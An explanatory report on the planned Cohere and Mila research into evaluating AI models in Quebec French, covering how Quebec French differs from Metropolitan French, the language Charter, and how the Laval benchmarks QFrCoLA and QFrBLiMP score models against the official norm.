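# The Cohere and Mila collaboration on evaluating AI in Quebec French

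## What did Cohere and Mila announce?

On 27 May 2026, Cohere and Mila announced plans for joint academic research on how to evaluate how well AI models perform across different languages and cultures. Cohere is a Toronto company that sells AI systems to businesses and governments, and Mila is a non-profit AI research institute in Montreal. They chose to begin with French in Quebec, the Canadian province where French speakers form the majority.

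These models are language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Developers train a model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece well, and then train it further on examples of good answers. Unless a user gives it documents or lets it search, the model can draw only on what it learned in training, so its grasp of Quebec depends on how much text from and about Quebec it was trained on.

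### What the text commits the two parties to

On 27 May, Cohere and Mila "announced plans to enter into" a collaboration, in a joint text that each published on its own site (Mila, 2026), so they had not yet concluded the agreement.

Cohere and Mila state some of their plans without conditions, though in broad terms. Cohere will support research into how leading models can get past standardised language and reflect the cultural, social and institutional setting in which people in Quebec use French. Mila's researchers and Cohere's technical teams will come together "as the work progresses", and they hope to produce practical insights for organisations that adopt AI in multilingual settings. A reader might think the project is mainly about new approaches to understanding how AI systems perform in different linguistic and cultural contexts, but the announcement lists these only among the things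 that the work "may include".

Valérie Pisano, Mila's president and chief executive, wants tools that suit Quebec's language and culture, and sees a chance for Mila's researchers to have leading models evaluated against the province's social and institutional realities. Joëlle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, who also has ties to Mila, argued that AI is most valuable when it reflects the people and institutions it serves, and that the nuance of Quebec's French is essential to getting business AI right. These two reasons are compatible but could lead to different research, because testing whether a model knows how Quebec's institutions work differs from testing whether it writes an acceptable letter to a bank's clients.

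The text of 27 May leaves out most of what an outsider would need in order to judge the project:

- the researchers who will do the work, on either side;
- the budget, and whether Cohere's support means money, staff time, computing power or access to its models;
- a timetable;
- the dataset, including whether the teams will write new test questions or reuse existing ones;
- the terms of publication, for the results and for the test itself;
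- the models to be tested, and whether Cohere's own are among them.

The announcement on Quebec French doesn't promise to make the resulting work widely available. Press releases often omit such commitments, but Mila has made one before. When it announced a partnership with ROOST on open-source tools for AI safety, Pisano said the partnership committed the institute to putting what it builds where any provider can use it.

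Some press accounts went further than the parties had. Hemmadi (2026), in *Quebec to explore using Cohere’s AI tools in public service*, wrote on 9 June that Cohere had worked with Mila to improve its models' French. Thirteen days earlier, that work was still a plan, and the plan concerned evaluation. BetaKit's *Cohere signs exploratory AI agreement with Québec government* likewise described an effort to build Quebec's cultural context into leading models. Pineau did speak of strengthening how AI systems are "evaluated, improved, and deployed", which gives this reading some support. But the research the parties outlined is mainly about evaluating models rather than retraining them.

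As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a paper, dataset or test from the collaboration. None of the entries in Cohere's *Research Papers* dated 12 September to 26 October is about Quebec. Cohere listed no follow-up in its company news between the announcement and the end of September, and neither did Mila between 26 August and 10 November. This is weak evidence about the work inside the two organisations, because academic research can easily take more than six months to produce a publication.

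The closest thing to a result is *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a project with a different origin. It contains 6,191 riddles by volunteer writers from 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country, including French in Canada. Cohere's research lab led the work with its volunteer community, and one of the many authors is at Mila. But Nguyen and colleagues recruited the writers through social media and personal networks, and *CulturalRiddles* describes a worldwide community effort with no particular focus on Quebec.

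### The two organisations

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, co-founded the company in 2019. It develops the Command language models and sells them to organisations, along with search tools and a workplace platform called North. The Royal Bank of Canada is a customer, according to BetaKit's *Cohere looks to capitalize on Montréal's AI talent with new office*. Cohere markets itself largely on the control it gives customers, who can run the models on their own machines. This matters to banks, hospitals and ministries that hold sensitive data. Its research arm, Cohere Labs, publishes openly and has built a family of multilingual models called Aya. In September 2026 Cohere signed an agreement to combine with the German firm Aleph Alpha. If regulators approve, the company will have more than 1,000 employees and headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Quebec signed an exploratory agreement with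 Cohere in June 2026 that involves no money, The Canadian Press (2026) reported. In October the federal government announced an investment of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere. The announcement took place at Mila, according to Rieger (2026) in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*.

Mila grew out of a partnership between Université de Montréal and McGill University. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, helped pioneer deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple computing units and underlies today's language models. Hugo Larochelle, a former doctoral student of Bengio's, took over the scientific leadership in September 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025). Mila's community includes more than 1,500 people, most of them students. Its *2024-25 Impact Report* records 1,222 student researchers and 657 research projects. The federal and Quebec governments fund the institute.

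Cohere and Mila both form partnerships routinely. In the autumn of 2026, Mila announced partnerships with Mozilla, national research centres in France and Germany, and two smaller companies. Cohere had signed up the universities of Toronto and Waterloo over the summer. The Cohere collaboration is easy to confuse with the "living" lab for Quebec culture that Mila and the public broadcaster Télé-Québec set up in August (Mila, 2026). That lab does not test language models and is meant to help viewers discover Quebec programmes and other cultural content.

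### The agreements of 2022 and 2025

Cohere and Mila had announced partnerships twice before. The agreement of 16 June 2022 covered natural language processing (software that handles human language) in general. Mila (2022) and Cohere said the company would gain exposure to the institute's latest findings and to a community of about 900 students, professors, researchers and startups. Cohere, which had opened its research lab only the week before, said it hoped to become the default toolkit for developers and researchers. The stated benefit for Mila was vaguer, a deeper understanding of what the technology could do. The announcement mentions neither French nor evaluation.

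On 3 July 2025, Cohere and Mila announced a second partnership and a Cohere office inside Mila. Cohere then had more than 400 employees, seven of them in Quebec, and Mila (2025) reported that the company expected to triple its Montreal staff within a year. Montréal International's *Cohere opens new office in Montréal* (2025) describes a 20-person office, which is about triple the seven. Cohere now presented French as a selling point, telling BetaKit that its support for several languages, including French, would help it serve companies and public bodies in Quebec. The 2025 announcement promised "new synergies" with Mila's researchers but named no project.

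The May 2026 announcement is the first of the three to give the partnership a research topic, but researchers at Cohere and Mila had already worked together on evaluation. Global MMLU (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025), which presents a multiple-choice test in 42 languages, was led by Cohere Labs and had a co-author at Mila and McGill. Researchers at the two organizations evidently write papers together without announcing it in a press release, so a future joint paper will not, by itself, show that the Quebec collaboration has produced something.

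### What evaluating a model involves

Cohere and Mila described the evaluation they have in mind as "multilingual" and "multicultural". The two differ because a model can be fluent in a language and still get the local context wrong. *Beyond translation*, from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, describes a model that replies in fluent Greek with an answer based on British law.

Cohere researchers have looked for the cause of such failures in training data. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, labelled samples from the datasets that developers use at successive stages of training, and found that explicit cultural content drops sharply after the first stage. Cohere's summary for general readers, also titled *The Culture Funnel* (2026), gives the sample size as over 5.6 million items. Adding languages widened the range of places in the data but did little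 to raise the share of cultural content. All six researchers work at Cohere Labs, and the summary does not mention Mila or Quebec. The finding suggests why a company that already sells a French-speaking model might want to test it on Quebec separately.

The usual instrument for such a test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which allows a fair comparison because every model faces the same questions. *CARTE* (2026), for instance, is a benchmark of 3,132 multiple-choice questions about France and its regions, in twelve subject areas that include culture, the economy and mobility. A question for Quebec in the same style might read:

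> In Quebec, what is a *dépanneur*?
> A. a breakdown mechanic
> B. a corner shop
> C. a night bus
> D. a spare tyre

The answer is B. In Metropolitan French, the standard French of France, it would be A. A program gives the model the question and compares the letter the model chooses with the answer key. Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right.

That share means little until one knows the chance level, the score to expect from random guessing. With four options it is 25%, with ten it is 10%, and with two it is 50%. One way to put different tests on a common footing is to ask how much of the distance between guessing and a perfect score the model has covered:

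(accuracy − chance level) ÷ (100% − chance level)

A model with 55% accuracy has covered 50% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on a ten-option test, 40% on a four-option test, and 10% on a two-option test.

Luck also affects scores, especially on short tests. Someone who guesses at 100 four-option questions will usually get between 17 and 33 right, so a model could score 30% by chance. Over 3,132 such questions, guessing will usually produce a score within about 1.5 percentage points of 25%, so 30% would be clear evidence of some knowledge.

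A model can score well below chance if it handles French well but applies the wrong variety. Suppose a test consists entirely of words like *dépanneur*, and a model always picks the meaning current in France. It will score zero, while random guessing would score about 25%. This is a real possibility for a regional variety, and an average over mixed questions can hide it.

A low score on Quebec material may also mean that the model is poor at French in general. Researchers check for this by running a matching test in standard French. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study from outside the collaboration, pairs two existing benchmarks of Quebec French with counterparts in Metropolitan French that test the same skills. If a model does well on the counterpart and badly on the Quebec version, the regional variety is the more likely cause. Cohere and Mila would thus have earlier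 work to build on.

The riddles that Nguyen and colleagues collected call for a short answer in the model's own words rather than a choice among options. Random guessing would therefore score close to zero, but the answers are harder to mark. Each answer gets a score from 0 (wrong) to 3 (correct), and only a 3 counts towards accuracy. A program that accepted only the exact reference answer missed about 47% of the responses that were eventually judged correct, most of them by native speakers.

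Another problem is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or their sources. Developers gather much of that data from the web. If the *dépanneur* question and its answer key are on a public page, a model may have been trained on both, in which case a right answer shows only that it memorized the page. Its score goes up, but it is no better at understanding people in Quebec. A milder form arises when question writers work from a public glossary that is also in the training data. It is harder to say what counts as cheating there, because studying a glossary is a good way to learn words. But the score then doesn't measure how well the model would handle an expression that no glossary covers.

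The obvious way to keep test questions out of training data is to keep them secret, but then outsiders cannot check them. Nguyen and colleagues instead released their riddles under an open licence and asked that nobody use them to train models, which works only if developers comply. Cohere and Mila have not said which approach they will take. The choice is delicate for them because Cohere trains its own models, and would have to keep any test its staff help to write away from the people and programs that assemble its training data.

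## How does French in Quebec differ, and why do models miss the differences?

Quebec French and Metropolitan French share most of their vocabulary and grammar. In *Right Tool, Right Job*, Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026) relied on the rules of syntax and agreement being largely the same everywhere when they trained a small model on French from many places and then tested it on Quebec material. A model that has learned mostly from France can therefore write several grammatically correct paragraphs to a reader in Quebec and still call lunch "déjeuner", which usually means breakfast there.

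### Everyday words and idioms

Quebec and France use overlapping names for meals but attach them to different times of day, as the language-course page Gymglish's *Repas idioms* sets out:

| Meal | Quebec | France |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | *déjeuner* | *petit-déjeuner* |
| Midday | *dîner* | *déjeuner* |
| Evening | *souper* | *dîner* |

The Office québécois de la langue française, Quebec's public language body, lists *dîner* as a preferred term for the midday meal. According to the entry, Belgium, Switzerland and various regions of France share this usage, though most people in France say *déjeuner*. *On se voit au dîner* ("See you at *dîner*") therefore means a noon meeting in Montreal and an evening one in Paris. Nothing in the sentence looks unusual, but an AI assistant that responds by booking a 7 p.m. table in Montreal has misread it.

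Other Quebec words have more varied origins. Correspondance's *Usages lexicaux propres au français du Québec* (2018) distinguishes old French words that other speakers have dropped (*piger*, "to take") from words that survive from the regional speech of France (*creux* for "deep"). Quebecers have also coined words, such as *motoneige* ("snowmobile"), and given existing words new meanings, such as *babillard* for "notice board". A few names come from Indigenous languages, such as *maskinongé*, a fish. The riskiest words for a model are those that Quebec and France use in different senses. *Maskinongé* is at least recognizable as unfamiliar if a model wasn't trained on it, but *creux* ordinarily means "hollow" in France, and that meaning often almost fits.

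Idioms are harder, because their meaning rarely follows from their words. *Attache ta tuque avec de la broche* literally means "fasten your woolly hat with wire", and Quebecers say it to warn someone to brace for what is coming. The equivalent in France is *attache ta ceinture*, "fasten your seatbelt". Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025) argue in *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* that a model can work out much of a regional variety's grammar from the standard language, but not its idioms, which come from a population's own history and culture. The argument is plausible for *attache ta tuque avec de la broche*, though some idioms are transparent enough to guess.

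### Borrowings, job titles and swear words

People in Quebec borrow from English, as in *checker* ("to check") and *matcher* ("to match"). The official norm is the usage that the OQLF recommends, which in these cases is *vérifier* and *correspondre*. Wasserman and Beauchemin point out that people in France freely accept both borrowings in informal speech, along with *fun* and *cool*. For email, the official norm is *courriel*, while people in France also accept *e-mail*. A model that picks up casual habits from France may therefore sound too English for an official letter in Quebec.

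Quebec also led the French-speaking world in creating feminine job titles. In the 1970s and 1980s, as women entered jobs that men had mostly held, Quebecers added an *e* to masculine titles to form words such as *une ingénieure* ("a woman engineer"). But the OQLF does not accept all of these titles. Its *Féminin des appellations de personnes en ‑eur* lists *chercheuse* as the word for a woman researcher and *chercheure* as a rejected form, because a regular feminine already existed. Sometimes Quebec and Europe differ only in how often they use a form. Quebecers mostly say *assesseure* for a woman assessor, while Europeans also say *assesseuse*.

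France was slower than Quebec to adopt feminine job titles. The Académie française (2014), the Paris institution that guards French usage, accepted feminine names for occupations but held that an official title should not reflect the person who holds it. On 28 February 2019, its members adopted a far more open report by a large majority, as Durand (2019) reported in *Grand chambardement à l'Académie française*. Models learn from text written before and after that date, so they may well have learned both usages.

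A paper on testing Quebec French misstates how Quebec and France differ on the word for a woman author. In a footnote to *QFrBLiMP*, Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) write that Quebec accepts *autrice* and *auteure* while France accepts only *auteure*. The OQLF's *Emploi des formes féminines autrice et auteure* confirms that Quebec accepts both, but the claim about France is wrong. In its 2019 report, *La féminisation des noms de métiers et de fonctions*, the Académie found *auteure* more common but *autrice* better formed, and noted some preference for *autrice* in universities. The Académie and the OQLF disagree instead about the masculine form, since the Académie thought calling a woman *auteur* could be justified and the OQLF advises against it. The footnote does little damage to the benchmark, because its sentences come from the OQLF's guide, but anyone writing new questions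 about job titles should not copy it.

Quebec's best-known swear words, the *sacres*, come from Catholic worship. *Tabarnak* derives from the tabernacle, the cabinet that holds the communion bread, and *câlisse* from the chalice. *Il fait froid en tabarnak* means roughly "it's damn cold". Friends may say this without offence, but a bank would never write it to a client. Softer versions such as *tabarouette* give the emphasis without the profanity. The official norm excludes words that people perceive as vulgar, so a model that follows it will not write *sacres*. It should still be able to interpret them, because a customer may type *ça marche pas, câlisse* to complain angrily that something doesn't work.

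### The official norm and the Charter

Quebec's official norm for French differs from that of Paris. The reference in the OQLF's *Politique éditoriale de la Vitrine linguistique* (2022) is standard French as people use it in Quebec. A usage qualifies if it is current, neutral or formal in tone, consistent with how French forms words and sentences, and free of borrowings that the OQLF judges excessive. It may be common to all French speakers or specific to Quebec.

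A test of Quebec French can therefore target the official norm or what people say, and the two overlap only in part. *Dîner* for lunch belongs to both, but *checker* belongs to everyday speech and counts as a mistake in a test based on the official norm. A model could do well on one target and badly on the other. For example, it might write excellent official letters but fail to follow a teenager's text message, or chat convincingly but use *checker* in a ministry notice.

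The OQLF publishes its advice on everyday usage in the Banque de dépannage linguistique (BDL), a free online guide that it launched in 2002. Since 2022 the guide has been part of a larger site, the Vitrine linguistique, which also contains a dictionary of specialised terms. Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues counted 2,667 articles in the BDL, on subjects from spelling to syntax. Many of the examples are marked in green if the OQLF prefers the wording and in red if it advises against it, so researchers can easily turn them into right and wrong answers. But the BDL also uses bold type for wording that suits only some contexts, such as informal ones, and a test with just two labels cannot represent this third category.

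Besides giving advice, the OQLF monitors the state of French in Quebec and enforces the Charter of the French Language. Quebec's legislature adopted the Charter in 1977 and extended it in 2022 through Bill 96. Under the Charter, French is Quebec's only official language. *Charter of the French Language Annotated* (2022), by the law firm Fasken, sets out the basic rights. Everyone may require public bodies and all businesses operating in Quebec to communicate with them in French. Workers may work in French, and consumers may demand information and service in French.

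Public bodies have the strictest duties. They must use French "in an exemplary manner", promote its quality, and write only in French unless an exception applies. Montreal's public housing office (OMHM) explains in *Application of the Charter of the French language* that people not covered by an exception may receive letters and emails only in French, and that communications that used to come in English may now come in both languages. An AI system that drafts such letters will write mostly in French.

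Private firms have more freedom, but those that market products or services in Quebec must make their websites and social media accounts available in French, according to *The Charter of the French Language and Language Laws*, a guide from the legal information group Éducaloi. The 2022 changes also brought smaller firms into francization, a process supervised by the OQLF and meant to make French the normal language of work. The QCGN, a network of English-speaking community groups, noted in its *Preliminary analysis of Bill 96* (2021) that the threshold would fall from 50 employees to 25. The same reform allowed the OQLF to order an end to certain breaches of the Charter, according to the official summary in the *Gazette officielle du Québec* (2022).

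Quebec has had a separate rule for software since 1997, when an amendment required all computer software to be available in French unless no French version existed (Gazette officielle du Québec, 1997). Publishers could also offer versions in other languages if the French version was at least equivalent in its technical characteristics. The legislators were thinking of operating systems and games. It is an open question whether a chatbot that reasons less well in French than in English would meet that standard.

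These provisions require French without specifying a variety. A chatbot that speaks only Metropolitan French would presumably count as available in French, even if it took "dîner", which means lunch in Quebec, to mean the evening meal. The OQLF's editorial policy presents the BDL as a means of promoting good French, with usages that the office prefers or advises against. Wasserman and Beauchemin describe the OQLF's recommendations as binding on public administration, education and commercial signs, which is too strong for the BDL. The Charter gives organisations a strong reason to want AI that works in French, but their main reason to want Quebec French is their readers.

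### Why a model may default to France

Quebec has about nine million inhabitants and France nearly seventy million, so Quebec supplies a small share of the French text that models learn from. Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues explain that a variety with more speakers and more digital text takes up more of the training data. Even a modest amount of text from Quebec alone is hard to find. Wasserman and Beauchemin trained their small model on 92 million words, which is tiny by commercial standards, and reported that no Quebec-only collection of that size existed.

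A small share of the training text can become an even smaller share of the answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a model's French training text comes from Quebec, and a user asks for an invitation to a midday meal. Without further clues, the model gives the Quebec word a 5% probability and the word used in France 95%. If the program always picks the most likely option, it will write *déjeuner* every time and never the Quebec word, even though both were in the training data.

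Clues in the prompt can reverse this. If the user's message contains an expression ten times as common in Quebec as elsewhere, the odds that the writer is from Quebec rise from 5:95 to 50:95, or about 34%, so France is still more likely. A second, independent clue of the same strength raises them to 500:95, or 84%, which makes *dîner* the more likely word. But many prompts contain no such clue. People who write to a company or a chatbot tend to use neutral French, which looks much the same in Montreal and Lyon, and they seldom mention where they live.

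Machine translation probably adds to the imbalance. Developers often have more material in English than in French and translate it automatically. Wasserman and Beauchemin, for example, used a language model to translate English exercises into French for a later stage of training. The web also contains so much machine-translated text that Google has had to filter its own translations out of the data it collects, according to *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen, 2023). The paper also found that translation systems tend to produce the standard form of a language whatever the user wants. If that holds for French, texts about Quebec that are machine-translated from English will tend to come out in Metropolitan French. Training the next model on those texts would then reinforce its tendency to write about Quebec in Metropolitan French.

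No one has measured how much each of these causes contributes for Quebec French. Asking a model the same question twice, and mentioning only the second time that the user lives in Quebec, would show whether it lacks the knowledge or merely has no reason to use it. If the second answer is better, the model had the knowledge. Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues in effect ran the second half of this experiment, because they told the models that each expression came from Quebec. Most models still did worse on Quebec idioms than on those from France, so the lack of a stated location cannot be the whole explanation.

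### The dialect gap

Researchers call the difference between a model's performance on a standard language and on a regional variety of it the dialect gap. One way to express it comes from *DIALECTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of dialects and closely related languages, which uses the relative drop:

(score on the standard − score on the variety) ÷ score on the standard

A model that scores 80% on Metropolitan French and 60% on Quebec French has a relative gap of 25%, because the 20-point drop is a quarter of its Metropolitan score. The same drop from 40% to 20% is a gap of 50%. Adjusting for guessing also changes the gap on multiple-choice tests. With four options per question, guessing earns 25% on average, so 80% is 73% of the way from guessing to a perfect score and 60% is 47% of the way, which makes the gap 36%. Readers comparing published gaps should check how each was calculated.

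In 2023, Kantharuban and colleagues tried to find out what the gap varies with. They tested machine translation on 30 dialects of seven languages and speech recognition on 33 dialects, also of seven languages, and compared each dialect's results with facts about the dialect and its speakers. They did not test French, and the systems they used, including a small version of Meta's translation model and OpenAI's Whisper for speech, are old by 2026 standards.

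The most consistent factor was how closely a dialect's vocabulary matched that of the form of the language that models handle best. This similarity had a correlation with performance of 0.69 for translation from a dialect into English and 0.48 for translation into the dialect, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Speech recognition systems also made fewer errors on the closer dialects. Population and total economic output had no statistically significant relationship with performance in either task. Output per person correlated weakly with better translation into English, but multilingual speech systems made more errors on the dialects of richer populations. Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues later summarised the study as showing that models generally do better on dialects with wealthier speakers, which these results do not support. Quebec's prosperity is therefore no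 reason to assume that models handle its French well.

The gap was wider for translation into a dialect than out of it. Kantharuban and colleagues suggest that a system can handle some unfamiliar words in its input, but has nothing to indicate that it should answer in the less common variety. The same asymmetry could arise in Quebec, where a chatbot might understand a question about *souper* and still reply about *dîner*. In translation, the systems that did best on the standard language also tended to lose the most on dialects, so general progress alone did not close the gap. Adding a small amount of dialect text eliminated the gap in some cases. For Low German, a regional language of northern Germany, the same added text improved translation into English, but translation into Low German remained poor.

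If similarity of vocabulary matters as much for French, the overall gap for Quebec should be small, because most words in an ordinary paragraph are the same in Quebec and France. A useful test therefore has to focus on where the two varieties differ. Unlike many of the dialects in the 2023 study, Quebec French also has a public body that defines its own standard. Researchers can use that standard as an authoritative answer key for formal writing, but not for everyday speech.

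## Do models follow the official norm of Quebec French?

Two benchmarks use the OQLF's online guide as their answer key. Researchers at Université Laval in Quebec City built both, independently of the Cohere and Mila collaboration. In the first, a model labels single sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. In the second, researchers measure which of two nearly identical sentences a model assigns a higher probability.

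### Judging one sentence at a time

For *QFrCoLA*, Beauchemin and Khoury (2025) extracted 25,153 example sentences from the guide by hand and used its green and red markings to label them acceptable or unacceptable. They also took 2,675 sentences from the Académie française's advice on usage to test how a model trained on the Quebec examples would perform on another source. In one pair of examples about a child's needs, *répondre aux besoins* is acceptable, while *rencontrer les besoins* is not, because it copies the English "meet the needs" word for word.

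About 69.5% of the Quebec sentences are acceptable, so a program that always answers "acceptable" scores 69.5% without knowing any French. Beauchemin and Khoury therefore also report the correlation between a model's labels and the answer key, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a program that always gives the same answer. Wasserman and Beauchemin trained their small French model on part of QFrCoLA and tested it on the rest. It reached 69.7% accuracy but a correlation of only 0.13, so it had learned very little about which sentences the OQLF accepts.

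Beauchemin and Khoury also tested several larger models that had not been trained on the task, including Llama, Mistral and Lucie, a model built for French. None did clearly better than the program that always answers "acceptable". They concluded that these models had not learned to judge Quebec French sentences, but the results are weak evidence for that. The software they used here was designed for models trained to decide whether one statement follows from another, and these models had no such training. The models failed in English too. Llama scored 58.5% on an English test of the same kind, where always answering "acceptable" earns 68.6%. Llama writes grammatical English, so its low score is more likely due to the method than to the model.

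The models that Beauchemin and Khoury did train on the task give more useful evidence. These models performed worst on anglicisms, which are words and constructions borrowed from English. Beauchemin and Khoury suspect that these are common in the web text from which the models first learned French.

### Choosing within a minimal pair

Comparing two sentences avoids some of these problems, because the model does not have to answer a question or understand an instruction. A minimal pair is an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one that differ in one element. Researchers give the model both sentences and calculate which one it assigns a higher probability. In one pair from QFrBLiMP, the second Laval benchmark, a customer complains *vous m'aviez dit que je ne pouvais pas compter sur vous* ("you told me I couldn't count on you"). The other version drops the *ne*, as most French speakers do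 in conversation.

The measure of surprise is perplexity. A model reads a sentence as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given the ones before it. For a sentence of *n* tokens with probabilities P₁ to Pₙ:

perplexity = exp( −(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₙ) ÷ n )

Perplexity is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability of the tokens. In an invented example, the mean log-probability is −2.0 for the sentence with *ne* and −2.6 for the one without, which gives perplexities of exp(2.0) = 7.4 and exp(2.6) = 13.5. The first sentence has the lower perplexity, so it counts as the model's preference and the model scores the point. A perplexity of 7.4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens at each step.

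Dividing by *n* prevents long sentences from scoring worse merely because they are long, but it can also favour them. For example, a sentence of ten tokens with a mean log-probability of −2.0 has a perplexity of 7.4. Adding an easily predicted word with a log-probability of −0.5 raises the mean to −1.86 and lowers the perplexity to 6.4. The longer sentence therefore scores better, although the model assigns it a lower total probability. This matters for pairs in which one sentence has an extra word.

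The method requires the probability a model assigns to each token of a sentence the researchers supply. Anyone can download an open model and compute these probabilities. Many companies sell access to a model through a website or programming interface that returns text but not all of these probabilities, so Beauchemin and colleagues left such models out of their tests. The companies themselves have the probabilities, so Cohere could run QFrBLiMP on any model it makes.

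### How the Laval team built and ran QFrBLiMP

Beauchemin and colleagues made 1,761 pairs from sentences in the OQLF's guide and sorted them into 20 grammatical phenomena, with 60 to 114 pairs for each. Twelve students, all native speakers of Quebec French, read every pair and picked the sentence they considered well written. The human score is the share of pairs on which the majority of the twelve agreed with the answer key.

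The team tested 77 open models, ranging from 77 million to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The upper limit was the most that their three graphics cards could hold. Two of the models, Aya 23 and Aya Expanse, come from Cohere. The table gives accuracy on five of the 20 phenomena for the human majority and three models: Qwen2.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba, Lucie, and Aya Expanse. The last row averages all 20, weighted by the number of pairs in each.

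| Phenomenon | Pairs | Humans | Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | Lucie (7 billion) | Aya Expanse (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-é* or *-er* at the end of a verb | 100 | 93.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| Verb agreement | 95 | 90.5% | 98.9% | 98.9% | 83.2% |
| Keeping *ne* in a negation | 114 | 93.0% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% |
| French word or anglicism | 113 | 81.4% | 64.6% | 66.4% | 60.2% |
| Stranded prepositions | 63 | 84.1% | 60.3% | 39.7% | 25.4% |
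| All 20 phenomena | 1,761 | 88.9% | 90.5% | 90.0% | 78.7% |

Models do best on frequent, regular patterns. *Mangé* ("eaten") and *manger* ("to eat") sound the same, so French speakers often confuse them in writing, but the surrounding words nearly always show which is right. Several models made no mistakes on this distinction, including a version of Bloom with only 1.7 billion parameters.

Larger models generally scored higher, but the gains shrank quickly with size. The same small Bloom model averages 87.8% over the whole benchmark, less than three points behind a Qwen model about forty times its size. Beauchemin and colleagues describe the largest models as levelling off just below the human score, although Qwen and Lucie are slightly above it on the weighted average. Either way, good models' overall scores are too close together to distinguish them well.

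French-specialised models did not clearly outperform general-purpose models of similar size. Lucie scored 90.0%, against 89.7% for a Qwen2.5 model of similar size, and Chocolatine 2 scored 88.6%, against 88.9% for a Qwen model of the same size. The training data of general-purpose models evidently includes enough French for them to learn most of what QFrBLiMP covers.

Aya Expanse, which Cohere released in 2024, did markedly worse than these models. Cohere trained it to hold conversations, and that training may have lowered its score. When Beauchemin and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1, the one trained to follow instructions scored 89.5% on keeping *ne*, against 94.7% for the other, according to their table. Their text gives a larger drop. They suggest that such training may overwrite grammatical knowledge. A simpler possibility is that people drop *ne* in conversation, so a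 model trained for conversation assigns the shorter form a higher probability. Aya's result doesn't show how Cohere's current commercial models would do, and no scores for them have been published.

### The trouble with stranded prepositions

Models do worst on prepositions left without an object, as in the English "the beam he hit his head on". Among the models that Beauchemin and colleagues highlight, Qwen scores highest at 60.3%, barely above the 55.6% they obtained by choosing at random. Random choices would score 50% on average, but on only 63 pairs they will usually score anything from 38% to 62%, so even Qwen's result is compatible with guessing.

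Beauchemin and colleagues blame a subtle, abstract rule that is rare in training text, and see in it a limit of current models. There are reasons to doubt this. By their description, a preposition must have an object, sometimes in the form of an added pronoun. Yet in their printed example the error is the added pronoun:

- marked acceptable: *La poutre que Michel s'est cogné la tête contre semble très dure.*
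- marked as an error: *La poutre que Michel s'est cogné la tête contre elle semble très dure.*

A careful writer would avoid both and use *contre laquelle* ("against which"). The error is harmless if it is only in the printed example, but if the data have the same labels, a model loses points for preferring the sentence that fits the rule as described.

The pattern of scores also looks suspicious, because many models fell far below chance. CamemBERT-large, an older French model, got none of the 63 right. Yet it scored 100% on another difficult phenomenon, which concerns what a writer may leave out of a subordinate clause, while failing on much easier ones. In the printed examples for both phenomena, the two sentences differ by one added pronoun, which the answer key counts as correct in one case and wrong in the other. A model that always preferred the longer sentence could therefore get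 both the perfect score and the zero. The perplexity formula also suits CamemBERT badly, because the model learned by filling in blanks rather than by predicting the next token.

The twelve students were also unsure. On average, 69.8% of them agreed with the majority on these pairs, the lowest figure for any phenomenon. If they had all answered at random, the figure would be about 61%. Because there were so few pairs and the students agreed so little, the stranded prepositions are weak evidence of a gap between models and people.

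### How much of the score is about Quebec?

Most of QFrBLiMP covers rules that apply wherever people write standard French, such as the one against *j'ai manger*. Quebec's official norm differs most clearly from usage in France in the category that tests the choice between a French word and an anglicism, such as *ancien toxicomane* or *ancien addict* for a former drug addict. This category contains 113 pairs, or 6.4% of the benchmark. A model that got all of these wrong and everything else right would still score 93.6%, well above the human majority.

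Models do poorly on these 113 pairs, and larger models do not do much better. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen scored 64.6%, while the small Bloom model scored 69.0%. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 reached 75.2%, still below the humans' 81.4%. With so few pairs, differences of a few points could be due to chance. But if the difficulty were grammatical, the largest models should do best, as they do on most other phenomena. *Addict* appears often in the millions of informal French pages used to train a model, so the model has no basis for treating the word as unlikely just because the OQLF advises against it.

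In September 2026, Wasserman and Beauchemin argued that QFrBLiMP measures agreement with the OQLF rather than grammaticality in general. Beauchemin had helped to build both benchmarks. Their evidence comes from the same small French model, which they entered in BabyLM, a yearly challenge to train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear. The model has 125 million parameters and scored 86.0% on QFrBLiMP, but this score is slightly inflated because they used the benchmark to choose the best of five stages of training.

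With the benchmark divided into four broad groups, the model did best on syntax (89.7%) and worst on anglicisms (80.2%). Because these groups are broader than the 20 phenomena, the anglicism score is not comparable with those for Qwen and Llama. Wasserman and Beauchemin expect the results for syntax and word forms, but not those for anglicisms, to carry over to Metropolitan French.

They also point out that a model can reject an anglicism for two reasons. It may have learned the official norm, or the word's letters and endings may be unusual in French. *Matcher* looks like any French verb, so only the norm gives a reason to reject it. About 66 million of the model's 92 million words of training text came from the French Wikipedia, whose contributors write formally and mostly avoid slang. A model could therefore also give the same judgment as the OQLF on *cool* because it has learned formal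 French, without having learned anything about Quebec.

### A key that native speakers do not always follow

Ordinary judgement sometimes differs from the key. On 21 of the 113 anglicism pairs, most of the twelve students chose the wording that the OQLF advises against. Yet the researchers had asked which sentence was well written, which invites people to recall what they learned at school, and had warned them after a practice round about phenomena that needed care. The students would probably have disagreed with the key more often if asked what they would say to a friend.

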